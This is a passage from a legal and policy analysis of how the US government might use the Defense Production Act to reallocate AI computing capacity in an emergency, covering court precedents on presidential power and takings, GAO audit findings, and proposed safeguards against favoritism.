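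Courts would probably defer to the government on whether an order was needed, since the Act lets the president allocate as he "shall deem necessary or appropriate". Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that even wording this broad has limits. She relies on a 1996 appeals court decision about a Clinton order on government contractors, which she reads as requiring a clear link between an order and the purposes of its statute. But the court struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports her argument less than she suggests. She accepts that courts defer more to presidents on national security. An order for 2,000 chips to forecast a hurricane would easily pass her test, but an order that stopped a training run because officials disliked the developer's public statements would be much more vulnerable to challenge, partly on free-speech grounds.

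Even a firm with a good case would struggle to stop an order in time. Courts normally grant an early injunction only to prevent harm that money can't repair, and the harm to a developer from losing a month of computing is mostly financial.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) limits what a president can do without a statute. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman lacked the power to do so. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power when it wrote the labor law of 1947. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but the administration had not used it because it considered the procedure too slow.

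Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the Court's main one. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. An order under Title I that tells a cloud company to run hurricane forecasts has Congress's authorization. An order that seized the chips themselves would have much weaker legal support, because Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953.

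Youngstown would also matter if the Act lapsed on 11 December. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that reproduced some of the lapsed powers, but he based it on other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, which would be a poor basis for ordering rented compute.

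The steel companies won 55 days after Truman's order, which is very fast for a Supreme Court case. A 30-day allocation of chips would have ended more than three weeks before a ruling that fast.

### Who bears the loss when a tenant loses its chips

Suppose the government takes 2,000 of the AI developer's reserved chips in Harbor's hall for 30 days. The developer saves the $7.2 million it would have paid for them at $5 per chip-hour. If it can find replacements only at $10 per chip-hour, they cost $14.4 million, so it is $7.2 million worse off, not counting the time its engineers lose.

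The developer probably can't recover this from the cloud company. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a firm from "damages or penalties" for anything it does or fails to do as a result of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service notes that this section doesn't expire with the rest of the Act, so a firm that obeyed an order in November would still be protected if the rest of the Act lapsed in December.

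If the order was for 2,000 chips and the cloud company cleared 5,000, it would struggle to claim the section's protection for the other 3,000, because it would have to show that clearing them resulted from compliance. Baker thinks the section doesn't cover tort claims, such as a patient's claim that a clinic's scans stopped and a doctor missed a tumor, but the text doesn't say so, and a company could argue that "damages" includes them. If the company lost, the government wouldn't have to reimburse it. The Supreme Court held in 1996, in a case brought by makers of Agent Orange, that the section gives firms a defense but not a right to repayment.

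An operator may have some protection even without a formal order. In 1976, a federal appeals court considered a claim over about 90 airliners that McDonnell Douglas had delivered late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. The government had often asked informally for military work to come first, and the court held that the Act could excuse the resulting delays. But without a written order, a cloud company might have to prove years later what an official said by telephone.

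The developer could sue the government instead. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and three Supreme Court cases about wartime orders suggest how a court would treat a displaced customer.

*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is the worst precedent for the developer. Omnia had a contract to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 output of plate and told it not to fulfill the contract. The Court accepted that a contract is property but held that the government had taken only the steel. Making the contract impossible to perform did not count as taking it, so Omnia received no compensation.

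In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), a paper mill at Niagara Falls had the right to draw water from a power company's canal. The government requisitioned all the electricity the power company could produce. The company then diverted the mill's water to its own turbines, and the mill closed for almost ten months in 1918. About 13 years later, the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's right to use the water and owed compensation.

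In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government took over a Chicago warehouse for a year when General Motors, the tenant, had about six years left on its lease. The Court held that compensation should reflect what a long-term tenant would charge for a short sublet, taking into account the cost of moving out. The government also had to pay for fixtures it destroyed or damaged, but the company couldn't claim lost profits. On this measure, a customer that reserved chips at $5 might claim the $10 short-term price and go on paying its supplier $5, which would cover the developer's $7.2 million.

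| What the tenant has | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A reservation that begins next month, on chips the operator will choose | Omnia | Probably no compensation |
| Exclusive use of particular machines that it is already running | International Paper | A reasonable but untested claim |
| A lease of the hall and machines, which the government takes over | General Motors | A strong claim, priced as a short-term sublet |

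The claim of the developer in Harbor's hall falls between those of Omnia and the paper mill. Like the mill, the developer was already using what the government took. But the mill's right to water counted as real estate under New York law, while a cloud reservation is usually a promise of service that lets the operator substitute other machines. The government could also argue that it asked the cloud company for 2,000 of its chips and the company chose whose work to stop. At Niagara, the government had demanded all the power, which left the supplier little choice. The developer would therefore have a better claim if the order specified its machines rather than only a quantity.

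The cloud company could even profit. If the government pays $10 for chips that the developer had reserved at $5, the company gains the same $7.2 million that the developer loses. Congress could correct this at no cost to taxpayers by requiring cloud companies to pass any such gain on to the displaced customer.

A set-aside can also cost operators money. Reserving 5,000 chips for 30 days would cost an operator $18 million in lost rent at $5 per chip-hour. Title I doesn't provide compensation for this loss, and a court might treat the set-aside as ordinary regulation, for which the government seldom has to pay.

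### What the auditors found

American agencies placed more than 2.5 million rated orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, according to GAO. The Defense Department placed about 2.1 million, or 84 percent, a figure its officials estimated from the number of contracts they had awarded. The Energy Department placed 412,204, all but four of them for nuclear weapons work. The Department of Homeland Security placed 1,536, the health department 82 and Commerce 13.

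In the same seven years the government issued only one allocation order, the April 2020 order for medical supplies. The health department used the order to make two companies sell it face masks they had imported. Officials told GAO that this was the first American allocation of finished products, since earlier orders had covered raw materials. The Commerce Department would therefore have little experience to guide it if it had to allocate chips or compute.

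GAO's most worrying finding for displaced tenants is that agencies generally can't tell whether a rated order made a company delay its other customers. Companies must report expected delays to rated orders but not to unrated ones, so after 2.5 million orders the government has no count of who waited or how long. This gap would matter more for compute than it does for aircraft bolts, because one order for compute could stop a hospital's work within minutes.

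Priority ratings can also conflict. During the pandemic, more than ten companies with priority ratings tried to buy the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators at once. Agencies began meeting to discuss such conflicts in spring 2020 and now hold a monthly working group, which seven to eleven agencies attended in 2024. Monthly meetings can prevent some conflicts between long-term programs, but if two agencies want the same 2,000 chips within a day, they need someone who can decide immediately.

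GAO has had some success in getting agencies to keep better records. In *Defense Production Act*, GAO director Russell (2025) told Congress that agencies had trouble tracking rated contracts during the pandemic. In July 2021 the White House budget office created a way to collect data on these contracts in response to a GAO recommendation, but only for COVID-19 awards.

### How much power the government should have

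In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy, and that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. Schadlow recounts a related objection from 2001, when Senator Phil Gramm called the Act the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". The government had used it that year to keep natural gas flowing to California, and Gramm blamed the state's shortage on bad policy. Similarly, an agency that failed to buy enough computing capacity could call the shortage an emergency and take capacity from others.

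In a paper published by the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra makes the most detailed legal case for restraint in using the Defense Production Act. She would require an order under the Act to have a concrete connection to national defense, address a specific threat and meet a tangible need. She was objecting to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used the Act to demand reports from developers. She argued in part that the Act has traditionally dealt with shortages, and AI was not in short supply.

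That argument weakens the case for a reporting rule but somewhat supports an order for compute, because chips are physical goods and were scarce in late 2026. Mehra also argues that the Act doesn't cover problems confined to one region or industry unless they affect national defense more broadly. That reading seems too narrow for disasters, since most hurricanes hit only a few states and nearly half of Homeland Security's rated orders were for disaster recovery.

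Baker, writing for Georgetown's CSET, argues that the Act's allocation power is so broad that presidents may hesitate to use it and firms may resist its use, which would leave judges to settle its meaning during a crisis. He wants Congress to say how far the power extends and whether an order can override other laws. For example, the Act doesn't say whether an allocation order would excuse a data center that lost grid power and had to run its diesel generators for longer than its air-quality permit allows.

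A clearer power would probably protect firms at least as much as it helped the government, although critics could argue that presidents will use it more often. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic suggests that officials can use a vague power as leverage, and a company that settles never gets a court to define that power's limits.

Schadlow, at the Hudson Institute, agrees with much of the critics' complaint about scope. She wants Congress to tighten the definition of national defense and limit the Act to projects that give the military capacity it needs or protect something whose loss would impair its ability to fight. She would leave a narrow exception for emergencies, which hospitals would have to rely on to get chips. She also proposes a board led by the Defense Department and the White House budget office to settle conflicts between agencies, because she considers the existing interagency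 committee "essentially moribund".

The critics' best evidence concerns subsidies and permanent rules. Moving 2,000 chips for a month is much closer to the Act's original purpose than either, and it ends when the storm does. However, an allocation order can take capacity from one named company and give it to another, which makes favoritism easier than it is under a general rule.

### Favoritism and advice from interested firms

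Recent spending under the Act shows why people might doubt an official's neutrality. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration announced several awards in the weeks before the November midterm elections, including $42 million for a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a close race, who appeared at the announcement. The money came from a $1 billion fund that Congress created without criteria for choosing projects.

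This doesn't prove that politics decided the awards, since the administration had declared gas supply and the power grid essential to national defense months earlier. The awards also used the Act's power to fund industry rather than its power to allocate. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell a good decision from a political favor. An allocation authority would have the same problem if it gave scarce chips to one of two similar hospital groups and the chosen group's chairman was a party donor.

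Advice from AI companies creates another conflict of interest. Officials would need it, because few of them know which computing jobs can stop safely or which clusters suit which work. The Act lets the government employ outside experts without pay and set up a reserve of executives for emergencies. None of the seven agencies GAO studied established such a reserve between 2018 and 2024. During the Second World War, many business executives worked for the War Production Board for a dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman complained that these executives could not be expected to act against their companies' interests.

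A large cloud company could mislead officials without lying. It might truthfully advise that medical work needs a security standard that its own data centers meet and its smaller rivals' don't, and so win all the government's business. Or, if it earns most of its money from services and its competitor is training a new model, it might recommend interrupting training runs but protecting "customer services". Mehra warns that agencies that depend on leading AI firms for expertise may write rules that start-ups can't afford to follow.

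Officials could reduce this risk by ranking the claimants themselves and asking companies only for facts that officials can check, such as how long a cluster takes to restart. They could also keep a written record of the advice and publish it after the emergency.

### Voluntary agreements and antitrust law

Cloud companies that met to decide whose customers to interrupt would normally risk an antitrust case, because competitors may not agree to divide up customers or capacity. Section 708 of the Act gives them a defense if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Both officials then monitor the agreement, which typically expires after five years. The section also gives companies a defense to breach-of-contract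 claims when they carry out an agreement during an emergency.

These safeguards take time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began work on an agreement for medical supplies in April 2020, established it in August and held the first meeting to implement it in October. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement came too late to have much effect. FEMA has since asked Congress for more flexibility on the waiting periods. Schadlow also wants a simpler process, because companies can't begin detailed drafting until several officials have been involved.

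Trump's use of the section for munitions in June 2026 followed a similar course. His 11 June memorandum found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. It authorized Hegseth to make agreements with industry but did not force any company to build missiles. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes the move as nine months in the making.

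An agreement on compute would be most useful if companies signed it before an emergency. The Transportation Department has renewed two shipping agreements every five years since the 1980s and 1990s, and its officials value the regular planning meetings. Cloud companies could agree in advance how to share the burden. To limit collusion, each company could report its customer list and spare capacity only to a government official, who would tell it how many chips to free without revealing its rivals' figures.

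### Safeguards for a 30-day emergency

Time limits are the easiest safeguard to write, but lawmakers tend to choose lengths that suit factories. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment in June that would stop the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year. The president could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress. The limit would apply to a ceiling on the whole cloud market but not to an order to one operator. A year also covers most of the time in which a new generation of chips gives an AI developer a useful lead, so a limit of 30 days, renewable only with fresh written reasons, would suit compute better.

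Before an emergency, officials could publish criteria for choosing among claimants, such as putting danger to life first, then the work that a week's delay would harm most. Criteria this general leave room for judgment, and claimants will describe their work to fit them, but they still give claimants a basis for appeal. If an official puts an advertising company ahead of a clinic, the clinic can cite the criteria to challenge the decision.

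The secretary of commerce already has to sign an allocation order, but a secretary who signs 40 orders in a night will know little about any of them. The order should also name the official who chose the firms and tenants, give the reasons in a sentence or two, and declare any financial interest the official has. This would take a few minutes and make it riskier for officials to do favors secretly.

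Auditors can expose a bad decision after a 30-day emergency, but they can't prevent it. Commerce's regulation already requires companies to keep records of these transactions for three years. Operators should also have to record which tenants they displaced, for how long and at what cost. Those records would fill the gap that GAO found. Schadlow's proposed board would publish scorecards every quarter, soon enough to influence decisions in the next emergency.

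The rule that firms must obey while they appeal makes sense for most computing work. If the government wrongly takes 2,000 chips from a training run and returns them a day later, the lost time is worth $240,000 at $5 per chip-hour, which the government can repay. Delaying hurricane forecasts by a day while a firm appeals could cause far greater losses. But repayment wouldn't help a patient whose clinic can't read an urgent scan, so an official should check that a job isn't a live medical service before the operator shuts it off.
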